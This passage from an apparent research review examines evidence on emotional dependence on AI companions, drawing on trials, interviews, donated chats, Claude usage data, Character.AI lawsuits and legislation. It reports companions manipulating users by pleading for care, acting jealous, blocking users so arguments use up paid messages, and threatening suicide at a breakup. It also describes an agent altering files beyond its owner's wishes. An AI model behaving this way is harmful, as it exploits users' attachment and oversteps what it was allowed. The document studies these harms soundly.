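Fang and colleagues' null result makes it unlikely that sticking to impersonal topics gives people much protection within a month, but it doesn't rule out a modest benefit. If the groups were equal in size, about 330 people had each type of conversation, and a comparison between two groups of that size would often miss a difference smaller than a fifth of a standard deviation. A fifth of a standard deviation is a large effect by the standards of the French trial.

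The trial did find that, in every condition, people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Those who trusted it more and found it more socially attractive were also more dependent on it. But nobody was assigned to use it heavily or to trust it, so these findings are correlational, like those from the surveys, even though the trial was randomised.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied about twice as many participants and did find differences, which they report in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They recruited a census-representative sample of 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished. They randomly assigned participants to discuss either emotional and personal topics or UK policy.

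Emotional conversation made people rely on the AI more, by 8.6 points on a 100-point scale. The effect grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. People also became more willing to confide in the AI and to seek AI companionship, but they rated these conversations less helpful than the political ones. After four weeks, their emotional health was slightly worse than that of people who had talked about policy, by 0.06 of a standard deviation.

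Part of the difference in reliance probably comes from the questions used to measure it. Kirk and colleagues counted people as relying on the AI if they wanted to discuss problems with it between sessions, acted on its advice or used information it gave them. Advice about a quarrel with a sister is easier to act on than a conversation about housing policy. The difference in emotional health doesn't have this problem, but it is tiny and may reflect a benefit of the political conversations. People who had emotional conversations for a month were no worse off than people in a separate study who talked to the AI only once, while those who discussed politics were somewhat better off. Kirk and colleagues did not randomise people between the two studies, so they treat this comparison cautiously and describe emotional conversation as a possible missed opportunity more than a direct harm.

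Neither trial quite tests design for usefulness, because the topic of a conversation is different from the aim of a design. A personal conversation can be useful, as when a widow asks a chatbot to help her plan a visit to her sister, while a nightly debate about tax policy may provide nothing but company. Dautenhahn's companion meets people's needs, many of which are personal. A better test would keep the topic the same and change how the machine treats the person.

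### Turning relationship-seeking up and down

Kirk and colleagues also did this in the same trial. They defined relationship-seeking as a combination of humanlike cues and attempts to build a relationship. The cues included humour, simulated emotion and claims of personal experience, and the attempts included the AI gradually revealing more about itself and expressing investment in the user.

The researchers controlled how relationship-seeking the chatbot was with a steering vector, which changes a model's internal calculations instead of its written instructions. A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained another list, *v*, that corresponds to relationship-seeking, and added a multiple of it to the model's own list, *h*, so that the model continued with *h* + λ*v*. With λ at zero, the model (Llama-3.1-70B, whose weights Meta has released)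 behaved normally. At +1 it was at its warmest and most relationship-seeking, and at −1 it was cold and formal. Participants talked to one of five versions in this range. The method lets researchers vary the trait fairly smoothly, and a participant can't undo it by asking the chatbot to behave differently.

The table gives the average differences between the versions with positive and negative λ, and between emotional and political conversation. Every row except the last is in points on a 100-point scale.

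| Outcome | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding | Emotional minus political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance on it | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort in confiding | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |
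| Emotional health after a month (standard deviations) | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.06 |

The row on helpfulness is the closest thing to a direct test of premise 6, that a machine can be worth having without seeking a bond. People found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging and likeable, but no more helpful. A true difference in helpfulness of more than about two points either way is unlikely. The relationship-seeking versions also made people 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and did not detectably improve their emotional or social health. So designers could remove much of the relationship-seeking behavior without users finding the product less useful.

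Relationship-avoiding models are less appealing than relationship-seeking ones, though the difference is smaller than a short test would suggest. In the first session, relationship-seeking models were 11 points more engaging, but by the twentieth the gap had narrowed to 4 points as people found them less engaging and the relationship-avoiding models more so. People also felt about 2.5 points better immediately after talking to a relationship-seeking model, but this benefit shrank over the month. Kirk and colleagues point out that companies usually train models on preferences from single interactions, which is when relationship-seeking looks best. Assistants might therefore drift towards friendship without anyone deciding that they should.

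Sadness at parting, by contrast, rose in all conditions, and faster with relationship-seeking models, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. Over the same weeks, people came to feel less understood. In a good human relationship the novelty also wears off, but people usually feel better understood as they get to know each other.

Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation of "wanting" from "liking", terms from addiction research. They classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, they expect one more to show this pattern. The figure was one in 11 when the model was relationship-seeking and the conversations were emotional, which is roughly what a companion app offers. The pattern is a warning sign more than a diagnosis, because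 "wanting" here means sadness when a conversation ends, and the classification does not require anyone to have lost sleep or neglected a friend.

The trial also tested behaviour by letting participants spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to their AI, and 44% did. People who had talked to it for a month were about twice as likely to do so as those in the separate study who had talked to it once. On average, relationship-seeking models got no more goodbyes than relationship-avoiding ones, because people also said goodbye unusually often to the coldest model. Nearly 16% of the people who said goodbye to that model felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. A merely functional assistant can apparently leave people feeling snubbed. This is consistent with the half of Dautenhahn's definition that requires social acceptability, and it counts against treating coldness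 as the safe choice.

Engagement and attachment both peaked at a relationship-seeking level (λ) of about 0.5, and people liked the most effusive version less and grew less attached to it. The researchers also scored 100 other models on the same behaviour and estimated that the median model released in 2025 had a λ of 0.28. A moderately warm general-purpose assistant may therefore foster more attachment than an effusive companion, and regulators or parents who look only for obvious relationship-seeking could overlook that assistant.

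The trial also bears on the deception argument. After a month, people who had talked to relationship-seeking models were about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems really are conscious or have feelings, although most still did not believe it. A single conversation had no such effect. Everyone had known from the start that they were talking to an AI, so labeling a system as an AI doesn't correct the belief that it can have feelings.

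The dial in Kirk and colleagues' experiment cannot isolate the effect of displayed need, because it turned up humour, simulated emotion, invented memories and apparent investment in the user all at once. The results are consistent with harm from either displayed need or humour. If the harm comes from a chatbot saying that it hates to be left alone, designers could remove such statements and keep the jokes. If it comes from humour, the problem is much harder, because people would have to give up something they enjoy and that looks harmless.

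### The trials that are missing

No published trial lasting months has compared a companion that displays need with an equally warm, attentive and capable one that doesn't, among people who are isolated, bereaved, very young or living with dementia. Existing experiments cover parts of this comparison. Horstmann and colleagues tested the effect of a robot's plea separately, in ten-minute sessions with students. Moyle and colleagues studied vulnerable people for ten weeks, but did not separate the effect of the robot's apparent needs from that of its company. The month-long chatbot trials recruited mainly from the general population, so their average results can hide a small group that does very badly.

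Researchers ask users whether they see less of other people, but they haven't asked those other people. Dautenhahn's worry about emotional resources is partly about people like a daughter whose mother stops phoning her, and a trial could survey both mother and daughter. No one has measured usefulness much beyond asking for a rating. A trial could check after six months whether users had taken their medicine, joined the choir they kept mentioning or made up with a brother.

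Ethical concerns explain some of this. A review board would be right to hesitate before letting researchers give lonely teenagers a chatbot that begs them to stay. But many people already use apps that do this, so a company could instead remove displays of need from the companions of a randomly chosen half of its users. Even that would need care, because people can grieve when a companion suddenly changes. It would be safer to randomise new customers, who do not yet have a companion, and follow them for a year.

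## What user accounts and conversation records show

Some people keep a companion for a year or more, and researchers have interviewed them, read their posts and collected their conversations. These records include long-standing bonds, which experiments lack. But most of the people in them chose to come forward, and the studies almost never have a comparison group, so the records are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens or what causes it.

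### A robot grandchild

In *The In-between Machine* (2015), Hoorn, Konijn and colleagues admitted that they had been modelling the wrong things. They worked on care robots in Amsterdam and had written software models of emotion, moral reasoning and creativity, hoping to build a complete artificial human. They changed their minds partly because of a documentary about their robot Alice, which had a girl's expressive face on a plastic body. The film followed Alice's visits to mentally fit women of about 90 who lived alone and felt lonely. The women met Alice at the laboratory and then several times at home over about two months.

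All the women treated the robot Alice like a helpless grandchild. When a fault made it look away, one woman told it, "You're not looking at me while I talk to you." Another joked about having to eat the biscuits herself because Alice couldn't. A few weeks later she put two slices of cake on a dish, asked whether Alice still couldn't eat cake, and was sorry that it couldn't. The women knew that Alice was a robot and that other people were listening. They seem to have imagined its needs, prompted by little more than a child's face and voice.

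Hoorn and colleagues call this the "grandchild effect" and approve of it. They think that having something to look after helps people who are cared for all day feel independent. Li similarly suggested, after the student texting trial, that people miss having somebody to give to. In the same paper, however, Hoorn and colleagues praise Alice for needing nothing. They describe a "dear-diary effect", in which the user can fill the whole conversation without having to respect anybody else's feelings. A 92-year-old woman with a large family said she was tired of being polite to visitors, and added, "A robot I can shut off."

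The two effects are compatible if the robot invites care but doesn't require it. The researchers' list of requirements describes roughly such a robot, one that must be childlike and won't demand social space. A woman who forgot to offer Alice cake faced no consequences. A chatbot that sulks when the user says goodbye also invites care, but it penalizes the user for withholding it.

The list also shows how much the team's view of usefulness had changed. The team now described emotion simulation, moral reasoning and creativity as things a robot "could" have. The essentials were to listen, speak clearly, remember, be patient and get the user to do things. One woman had meant to write to a friend for two weeks. When Alice asked about the friend, she felt a little ashamed and started writing. Another said she would do her exercises more often if Alice asked her every day, because she would like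 to do it for Alice. In both cases the bond was part of what made the robot useful. An alarm clock could have reminded either woman, but it probably wouldn't have made the first one feel ashamed.

Hoorn and colleagues say that this is not hard evidence. A hidden technician operated Alice, so the women were partly enjoying another person's conversation. They also had a film crew in the house, and people who had heard about the robot phoned or sent newspaper articles. This attention made the women less lonely, but it would fade as such robots became common.

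The trust that Alice inspired also raises a privacy problem. The researchers say that a companion robot must guarantee privacy, but they also recommend camera eyes and describe how carers could use them to monitor a person's health. In a separate television report, a woman told the robot Zora that she was throwing away her depression medication. She may have said so because the robot didn't seem to be anyone in particular. Telling a nurse could protect her health, but it would betray her trust.

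### When the companion asks for care

The women seem to have imagined Alice's need for care, but some chatbots produce messages that ask for care. The closest match to Dautenhahn's caretaker paradigm is *Too human and not human enough* (Laestadius and colleagues, 2024), a study of mental health harms from emotional dependence on Replika. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites it when describing users who put a chatbot's needs before their own. Replika has no needs in the ordinary sense, so these users were setting aside their own needs for ones that the app only displayed.

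*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports some of what AI companions say to their users. The researchers interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI when they were about 18 to 25. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories, so the researchers could read what the companions had written as well as hear what users remembered. They drew their themes from this material rather than fixing them in advance, and called one "soliciting care".

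A 20-year-old woman told her AI companion each morning that she loved him. He then asked repeatedly whether she meant it or only wanted him to meet a need of hers. "I kept swearing—but he just wouldn't believe me," she said. She came to think that he might need company more than she did, since he could feel alive only while they were talking. A 24-year-old man had a companion that ran on ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells as an assistant. When he mentioned that he was tired of studying and asked how it was, it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He dropped the subject of his studies and asked what was worrying it.

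Another woman changed how she described her life to protect her chatbot's apparent feelings. Its replies sounded jealous when she mentioned her boyfriend, so she began to call him "my boy best friend", and the replies became a little less jealous. When she travelled to his city, the chatbot sent notifications to her phone asking why she was with someone else, which she disliked.

A 23-year-old woman said that her AI boyfriend would angrily block her during arguments, and she then had to apologise to win him back. The app allowed a certain number of free messages a day, and arguments used them up quickly, after which she had to pay. The British *Principles of Robotics*, drafted in 2010, had warned of a similar problem, in which a manufacturer claims that a robot has needs that cost its owner more money.

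In the most extreme case, a woman was dating a character that another user had based on a mentally ill man in a book. When she tried to break up with it, it threatened to kill itself. She knew it wasn't a real person, but the experience scared her enough that she hesitated to try an AI relationship again. Six of the 16 relationships had ended by the time of the study, so a companion's resistance to a breakup does not always stop users from leaving, and sometimes it repels them.

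Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design AI companions to keep their users. They propose the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for interfaces that benefit the product by exploiting people's urge to look after a relationship. The term fits the paywalled arguments, but interviews with users can't establish why a system behaves as it does. A company might have trained it to prolong conversations, or the model might be imitating romantic fiction or following a character description that a user wrote. The company's responsibility differs in each case, even though the user hears the same plea.

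Their sample also favours dramatic relationships. The researchers recruited on Reddit, RedNote and Discord, approached some people who had posted publicly about their companions, and asked about conflicts. Participants chose which excerpts to share. Even so, the interviews include kinder moments. One woman's Replika, which later made her doubt her decision to delete it, gave her the useful advice that it might be good for her to go out and talk to people. It also reminded her that she could come back to it, adding that until then she always had Replika.

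### Teenagers who felt guilty about leaving

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, looked for similar experiences among teenagers. They collected 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities, filtered them by keyword, and used a language model to pick out those probably written by someone aged 13 to 17. A model then extracted passages about the writers' experiences, and software checked that each passage appeared word for word in the original post. This left 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts. Another program grouped similar quotations, and the researchers interpreted the groups.

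Some teenagers liked chatbots because they made no demands. One described theirs as a therapist, friend and partner in one that never asked for anything in return. Others said their characters seemed upset when told that the user would be away. One teenager felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though they knew all along that it wasn't real. De Freitas thinks this sort of guilt might explain why heavier users see less of other people. A single post can't test that explanation, but this one does describe the mechanism.

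Other teenagers used the same kind of relationship to get better at dealing with people. One practised romantic conversations with a chatbot and then told a crush how they felt. Another tried out pronouns in chats because it was less awkward than doing so with a person, and came to understand their gender more clearly. In these posts, the companion did the user some good, even if it also encouraged attachment.

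Many users describe the opposite. A student close to exams kept choosing the chatbot over revision. Another did well in several hard classes but took no pleasure in it, because they were still thinking about the chatbot while the teacher spoke. School grades would not reveal that second case. A third described giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people.

| Theme in the Reddit posts | Posts |
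|---|---|
| Guilt, stigma, academic trouble, excessive use or loss of control | 1,730 |
| Comfort from a companion that is always available | 1,553 |
| Unwanted romantic, sexual or gendered behaviour by chatbots | 801 |
| Dependence that affects relationships, well-being or the sense of reality | 844 |
| Updates, subscriptions, data practices and technical failures | 584 |

A post can appear under more than one theme. The first row covers 44% of the posts, but this is not an estimate of the share of teenage users who have such problems. The keyword search gave extra weight to posts that combined attachment with distress, or heavy use with recovery. The instructions for extracting quotations also put dependence and difficulty stopping near the top. Teenagers who tried a companion for a week and got bored would rarely post about it, and the search would probably have missed any posts they did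 write.

Nobody verified the writers' ages either. In a test on 1,000 posts, about 95% of the posts the model labelled as teenage matched the reference labels, but the model missed about a quarter of the posts that should have qualified. The grouping program also left 38% of the quotations unassigned. Namvarpour and colleagues therefore use their results to show what people describe, not to estimate how common it is.

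### What people write to their companions

Donated conversations come closer to showing how common a behaviour is, because researchers can look for it in everyone's messages, including those of people who never thought of it as a problem. Nguyen and colleagues started with 303 adult users of Character.AI and Replika who had taken part in an earlier survey, 167 of whom had agreed to donate their chats. They excluded people who had given only screenshots. They also excluded conversations that were entirely storytelling, because lines written for a fictional character reveal little about the user. That left 114 transcripts from 110 people.

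Three to five people read each transcript and marked 14 behaviours that might point to emotional overreliance, which the researchers define as reliance that becomes compulsive or exclusive or reduces a person's autonomy. They separately marked 35 kinds of harm and kept a label only when most readers agreed on it.

| Found at least once | Transcripts (of 114) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the 14 behaviours | 72 | 63.2% |
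| Treating the AI as a genuine companion | 58 | 50.9% |
| Sharing private life | 35 | 30.7% |
| Seeking the AI itself as a source of comfort | 16 | 14.0% |
| Calling the AI uniquely able to meet one's needs | 5 | 4.4% |
| Saying one has no need to talk to others | 5 | 4.4% |
| Compulsive return | 1 | 0.9% |
| Any observable harm linked to the AI | 12 | 10.5% |

The 63.2% figure is less alarming than it sounds because it includes mild cases. For example, a user who asked a chatbot about its "life as a spy" counted as treating it as a genuine companion. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that none of the 14 behaviours proves a problem. The signs that most worry critics, such as having no need of other people, appeared in fewer than one transcript in 20. They may be more common, since people don't necessarily tell a chatbot that they have stopped calling their friends.

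Users showed one of the 14 behaviours in 9.8% of their messages overall, but 61% of those messages came from five transcripts. An average across all users would therefore make the typical user look more involved than they are and hide the few whose relationships are intense.

One woman among those harmed told her romantic companion, Alaric, that she felt guilty for not having made more time for it. She also credited it with keeping her alive, and it had encouraged her to see a doctor if her health got worse. Her relationship with it would be hard to classify as either beneficial or harmful. A man whose wife of 20 years had cheated on him had almost the opposite problem, a companion that was too inattentive. When he told his Replika about it, it asked him his name. He was heartbroken and felt that it wasn't listening. Similarly, Kirk and colleagues' coldest model left some people feeling worse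 after a goodbye.

The categories in the count of harms include "dependency" and "attachment", so they partly overlap with emotional dependence by definition, which weakens the evidence linking overreliance to harm. Some of the other harms are bad feelings that followed reasonable advice. One chatbot encouraged a distressed woman to see a therapist, which reminded her that she couldn't afford one. She felt worse in that moment, but a useful companion might well have given the same advice.

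Only 63 people's files had usable dates, and half of those files covered about two and a half hours or less. The average was 92 days because a few covered many months. Most of the transcripts could show what someone said to a companion but not whether they had come to depend on it.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether language models could identify the behaviours in place of human readers. At least one set-up performed satisfactorily for 12 of the 14 behaviours. None found any examples of the other two, compulsive return and having no need to talk to others. These were the rarest behaviours in the sample, so the models had few examples to find, but they are also the most relevant to whether a chatbot is displacing people. The test used one positive example for every four negative ones. Positives make up a far smaller share of real conversations, so a larger share of the behaviours the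 models flagged would be false positives.

### Attachment in 1.5 million conversations with Claude

Automated labelling makes much larger samples possible but is somewhat less accurate. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used it on 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. One version of Claude screened out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable version rated the rest for emotional attachment and for reliance, each on a scale from none to severe. Most people don't think of Claude as a companion, and software development accounted for around 40% of its use.

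About one in 360 conversations, 4,150 in total, were labeled as showing moderate or severe attachment. A user with moderate attachment might tell Claude that it understood them better than anyone, while one with severe attachment might say that they didn't know who they were without it. Moderate or severe reliance, meaning that the person had trouble functioning without the AI or was distressed when it was unavailable, was found in 3,850 conversations, some of which may also have been labeled for attachment.

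These rates are small, but assistants have many users. The researchers give the example of a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day. At Claude's rate, about 277,000 of them would show moderate or severe attachment, though that rate may not apply to other products, which attract different people and behave differently. The figure also counts conversations rather than people, so it could include dozens from one devoted user and miss users whose attachment doesn't show in any single conversation.

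One in 360 is far below the 14% of donated transcripts in which users sought comfort from the AI. The gap suggests that emotional relationships make up a much larger part of what people do on companion apps, as one would expect, but it does not show that these apps cause 50 times as much attachment. The donors had chosen an app for characters or companionship and then volunteered their chats. Each transcript could also contain many sessions, and the two figures rely on different definitions.

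The Claude records give more detail about the form attachment takes. Attached users most often treated Claude as a substitute therapist, and romantic partner was also a common role. Some users kept "memory files" with names, anniversaries and a shared history so that they could continue the relationship in a new conversation. The great majority were attached to the AI as they found it, so attachment to an assistant doesn't depend on users inventing a character for it.

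Reliance could also develop without much sign of romance. In the most severe cases, people worried about message limits and consulted Claude before almost everything they did, such as deciding whether to shower or eat first. About a quarter of the users with moderate or severe reliance seemed to have no working support from other people. The summaries of these cases don't mention Claude claiming to need anyone. It was answering questions, as an assistant is meant to, and the help may have been good each time. Judging the product by single answers would miss how much of the person's day had come to depend on it.

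Users' ratings aren't a reliable guide to this either. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, conversations of these kinds got a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was lower when people had clearly acted against their own values, often by sending a message that Claude had written and then regretting it. A company that wants to know whether its companion is useful would have to ask users later than most companies do, once they have seen the consequences.

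Claude's labels fell within one level of a human rater's on a four-level scale more than 95% of the time. This is a fairly forgiving standard, because "mild" and "moderate" count as a match, and the figures above depend on the boundary between those two levels. Several of the researchers worked for Anthropic, though few outsiders could have done the study because only the company has the conversations.

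### Assistants that became partners

Six of the 16 people whom Chen and Hiniker interviewed had developed romantic feelings for general-purpose assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. Two of them described conversations that a parent would not have expected from the product's label. One woman's relationship began when her AI wrote an essay on a topic they had been discussing and thanked "my human partner" at the end. She asked what it had just written, it asked whether she would be willing, and she said yes. Another woman's DeepSeek companion told her that it truly existed and that this "was simply the truth".

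People can also deliberately turn an assistant into a companion. *A Life of Its Own* reports interviews with ten women, aged 19 to 37, who had added memory, timers or tools to general-purpose models. Six had never programmed before. Nine described the result as a romantic partner. The women had installed these additions themselves and knew how they worked, but many still felt that they were living with someone who made his own choices.

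One user set a timer that woke her agent at intervals. On one occasion, without being asked, it looked up the website of a school she had once mentioned regretting not attending, and she was moved. She said that "waking him up was programmed" but that what he did next was his own decision. She had left that choice to the model, and she took the result as evidence that it had been paying attention to her.

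These women worked hard to meet needs they attributed to their agents. The owner of the timer connected an email account so that her agent could write to pen pals, and deliberately left him some privacy. Setting it up was exhausting and he used it only a few times, but she didn't regret it. Another woman built a file where her agent could record its wishes. She said she had first come to the agent for her own desires, and wanted to respect its wishes too only after she began to see it as a partner. Neither woman had been sold a product that was meant to need care. They moved from Dautenhahn's assistant paradigm to her caretaker paradigm of their own accord, and seem to have found it worthwhile.

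The ten women kept control of their agents, however. One let her agent order takeaway but had it ask before spending her money. Another changed her agent's permissions to read-only after it altered files on her computer and broke its own messaging connection. These women are hardly typical, since the researchers recruited them through a single social media platform and most people don't build their own AI partners. Users of commercial apps, for example, have no file permissions they can change as the second woman did.

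The same study examined the code of 12 open-source projects, including four companions and four assistants, and found Dautenhahn's distinction in places users can't see. Both kinds used memory, timers and unprompted messages, but for different purposes. If a user doesn't open the program all afternoon, an assistant called Sentient can use the time to remove duplicate records and resolve contradictions in what it has stored. A companion called pulse can explore, create something, send a message or rest. Even if it rests, it saves a note about the afternoon that later becomes part of its own history.

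The systems also differed in why they contacted users. The assistant GAIA gets in touch about reminders or tasks that the user has explicitly set. The companion Miru is instructed that a long absence may mean coldness, and it treats silence as a reason to send a greeting. A person can dismiss a reminder that isn't useful, but it is harder to dismiss a message that says only that someone was thinking of them, because doing so can feel like a snub. Another companion in the sample, N.E.K.O, stops contacting people for a while after they say goodbye, so companions don't have to treat silence as a reason to make contact.

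The researchers read the code without running it, so they can say what the programs allow but not how often any of this happens. They also couldn't inspect commercial companions, whose code is private.

### When a company changes the companion

Sudden product changes are a little closer to an experiment than interviews and logs are, because a company alters every user's companion at about the same time, regardless of what else is changing in their lives. Examples include Replika's removal of erotic role-play in 2023 and the closure of Soulmate, another companion app. In a study by Jaime Banks (2024) that Nguyen and colleagues summarise, Soulmate users described the closure as the loss of a relationship, and some reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping.

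A larger example came in August 2025, when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and at first removed GPT-4o from the standard menu. Many users protested, including some who had become attached to GPT-4o's personality, and OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. One post in the Reddit study compared the update to an unwanted breakup. The episode resembles the swap Lakhan proposed to distinguish a bond from reliance on a service. But some users may have protested because the new model disrupted their work or wrote in a style they disliked, so the size of the backlash is a poor measure of attachment.

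The teenagers' posts show more clearly what people miss. One wanted a character's old wording, emojis and excited punctuation back. Another said that after an update the character was dead to them. Some copied their old conversations into a new account, and one used an AI coding tool to build a replacement platform because they found it unbearable to wait for the service to return. But one user who could have recreated a character on another service said it wouldn't feel like the same companion.

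Such attachment gives a company power over its customers. One user kept renewing a subscription because they couldn't bear to lose access, and another considered spending money they didn't really have to see how a new companion would develop. The companion doesn't have to plead in cases like these, because the user knows that the company decides whether the companion will exist next month.

Changes meant to protect users can also hurt them. Some of the young people whose posts Namvarpour and colleagues read supported limits on sexual content but objected to losing access altogether. One said an app had helped them manage their mental health and was now closed to them because they were a minor. The app may not have helped, since people can't easily tell what would have happened without it. But if it did, removing a companion overnight simultaneously takes support away from everyone who depended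 on it.

Grief after a companion changes is good evidence that the user had bonded with it. It isn't evidence that the bond was bad for the user, any more than grief for a dog is evidence that keeping one was a mistake. We also can't tell from these episodes how many users were affected, because people who weren't upset had little reason to write about it. To treat such a change as a natural experiment, researchers would need measurements from before it and a comparison with users whose companions stayed the same.

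The women who built their own agents reacted to technical failures in different ways. One said unrepaired bugs affected her mood a little but not the relationship. Another felt hurt when her agent failed to remember her, although she knew it was an engineering problem. She redesigned the system with the agent's help. A third spent a long time correcting Claude's repeated mistakes in choosing tools, but eventually lost patience and began talking more to GPT.

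## Lawsuits, laws and company rules on emotional dependence

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he started using Character.AI in April 2023, and he died by suicide in February 2024. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, in federal court in Florida. She also sued Google, its parent company Alphabet, and the app's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas (not the Harvard researcher of the same surname).

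Much of Garcia's case is about how the chatbots were designed. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (Garcia, 2025), she told a US Senate subcommittee that the company built them to seem human, win children's trust and replace the people in their lives. According to her complaint, the characters stuttered to seem nervous, said "Uhm" and showed moving dots as if someone were typing, and many insisted they were real people when a user asked.

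In one exchange in the complaint, Sewell asked a character based on Daenerys Targaryen, from *Game of Thrones*, not to hurt herself. The character promised, then asked him to stay faithful and ignore the romantic interest of other women. He wrote in a journal that he and the character both became very depressed when they were apart. If the complaint is accurate, he was attached to the character and also felt responsible for it. The Harvard working paper on caregiving predicts that users with both feelings will find it hardest to leave.

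### A defective product or protected speech

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss. At that stage a court assumes that the plaintiff's account is true and asks only whether it would support a legal claim. Conway let most of the claims go ahead, including negligence, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices. She dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and dismissed Alphabet from the case.

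The defendants argued that Character.AI was not a product, so product liability law did not apply. Conway held that it was a product where the claims concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Her examples of design complaints included that the app lacked age checks and that its characters were programmed to use human mannerisms. She also accepted that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control, which was enough to allege a duty of care.

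The defendants also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred all the claims. Conway allowed Character Technologies to assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was not ready to hold that a language model's output was speech.

In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman says the judge was plainly wrong to doubt that the chatbot's output is speech, because he thinks stringing words together is speech. He also rejects her distinction between the app's design and its expression. He thinks nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does, and that a developer's design choices are themselves expression. He cites an Illinois ruling on the game platform Roblox, in which the court thought "addictive" was just another way to say the game was engaging.

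The distinction is difficult to draw when a character displays need. Novelists often write characters who beg someone not to leave, but when a companion character begs a user to stay, the plea may also result from a decision to train or instruct the model in a way that keeps people talking. A court could treat the plea as expression or as evidence of a defect. Goldman's argument is less convincing for features such as a timer that sends a message whenever the user goes quiet, since a court could order a company to change the timer without restricting what any character may say. He would probably reply that the timer is expressive too.

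The case never went to trial, so the parties did not have to produce evidence there on whether the design caused Sewell's dependence and whether that dependence contributed to his death. According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a summary of court records published by an app maker, the parties reported a settlement in principle in January 2026. On 15 October the plaintiffs dismissed the case with prejudice, which means they cannot bring it again. The settlement terms are not on the public docket.

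### The other suits

Three more families' suits against Character Technologies ended in the same month. One of the plaintiffs described her agreement as part of a "global settlement" with numerous claimants, which a California probate court had approved in July. Moen found that, as of 25 October 2026, no court had held any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. A company may settle because it expects to lose or because it wants to avoid an expensive and embarrassing trial, so the settlements are poor evidence about what the chatbots did.

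State governments have also brought cases. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies, and a newly unredacted version of the complaint alleges that chatbots encouraged users to starve and injure themselves (Oberoi, 2026, *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*). Those allegations concern dangerous content, which could harm even someone with no attachment to the character.

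Makers of general-purpose assistants face similar suits. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their teenage son died by suicide. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that OpenAI had designed it to foster psychological dependence. Florida sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law in June 2026, and at least six more states did so on 14 October. According to Moen, no court had yet ruled on any of the state suits against OpenAI. If these cases reach judgment, they may show whether a company can be liable for dependence on a product it sells as an assistant.

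### Character.AI in bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, three days before Garcia dismissed her case. It filed under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets. KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* reported that Disney had agreed to buy some of the company's assets.

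Character.ai is selling its consumer platform, but the sale is not final. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on 2 December, names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the brand, website, mobile apps and AI models, with a bid worth over $32 million. Disney is to pay $20 million for a non-exclusive licence to some of the intellectual property and for certain legal claims. A bankruptcy court in Delaware has scheduled a hearing on both deals for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete them around 31 December. Another bidder, Immersive Holdings, can buy the platform if the sale to Smirks and Pangs fails.

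Little is publicly known about the winner, which Dent (2026) called a mystery company in *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the company was formed a day before it bid, and that the deal, then worth $10 million, put no privacy limits on the buyer. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale of users' data.

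Two days after Hong's article, the company said the buyer would not receive under-18s' accounts or any data associated with them. Adults' accounts, characters and chat histories will transfer so that those users can carry on without interruption. This answers part of the states' objection. But the company may count a teenager who gave a false age as an adult, and adults have also told these characters things they would not want a stranger to own.

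The sale also makes the future of the company's limits on minors uncertain. Giella recounts in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in 2025. The company did this voluntarily, and it was among the strictest steps any large companion company had taken. In the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the states warned that the restrictions were incomplete and that a future owner could reverse them. The buyer says it is committed to the platform's safety standards. The sale excludes minors' existing accounts, but new minors could still sign up, so how well that commitment protects them will depend on how the new owner checks ages.

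### What California requires, and what it dropped

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) is the first US statute written for companion chatbots in general that lets injured users sue. The governor approved it in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives humanlike responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions.

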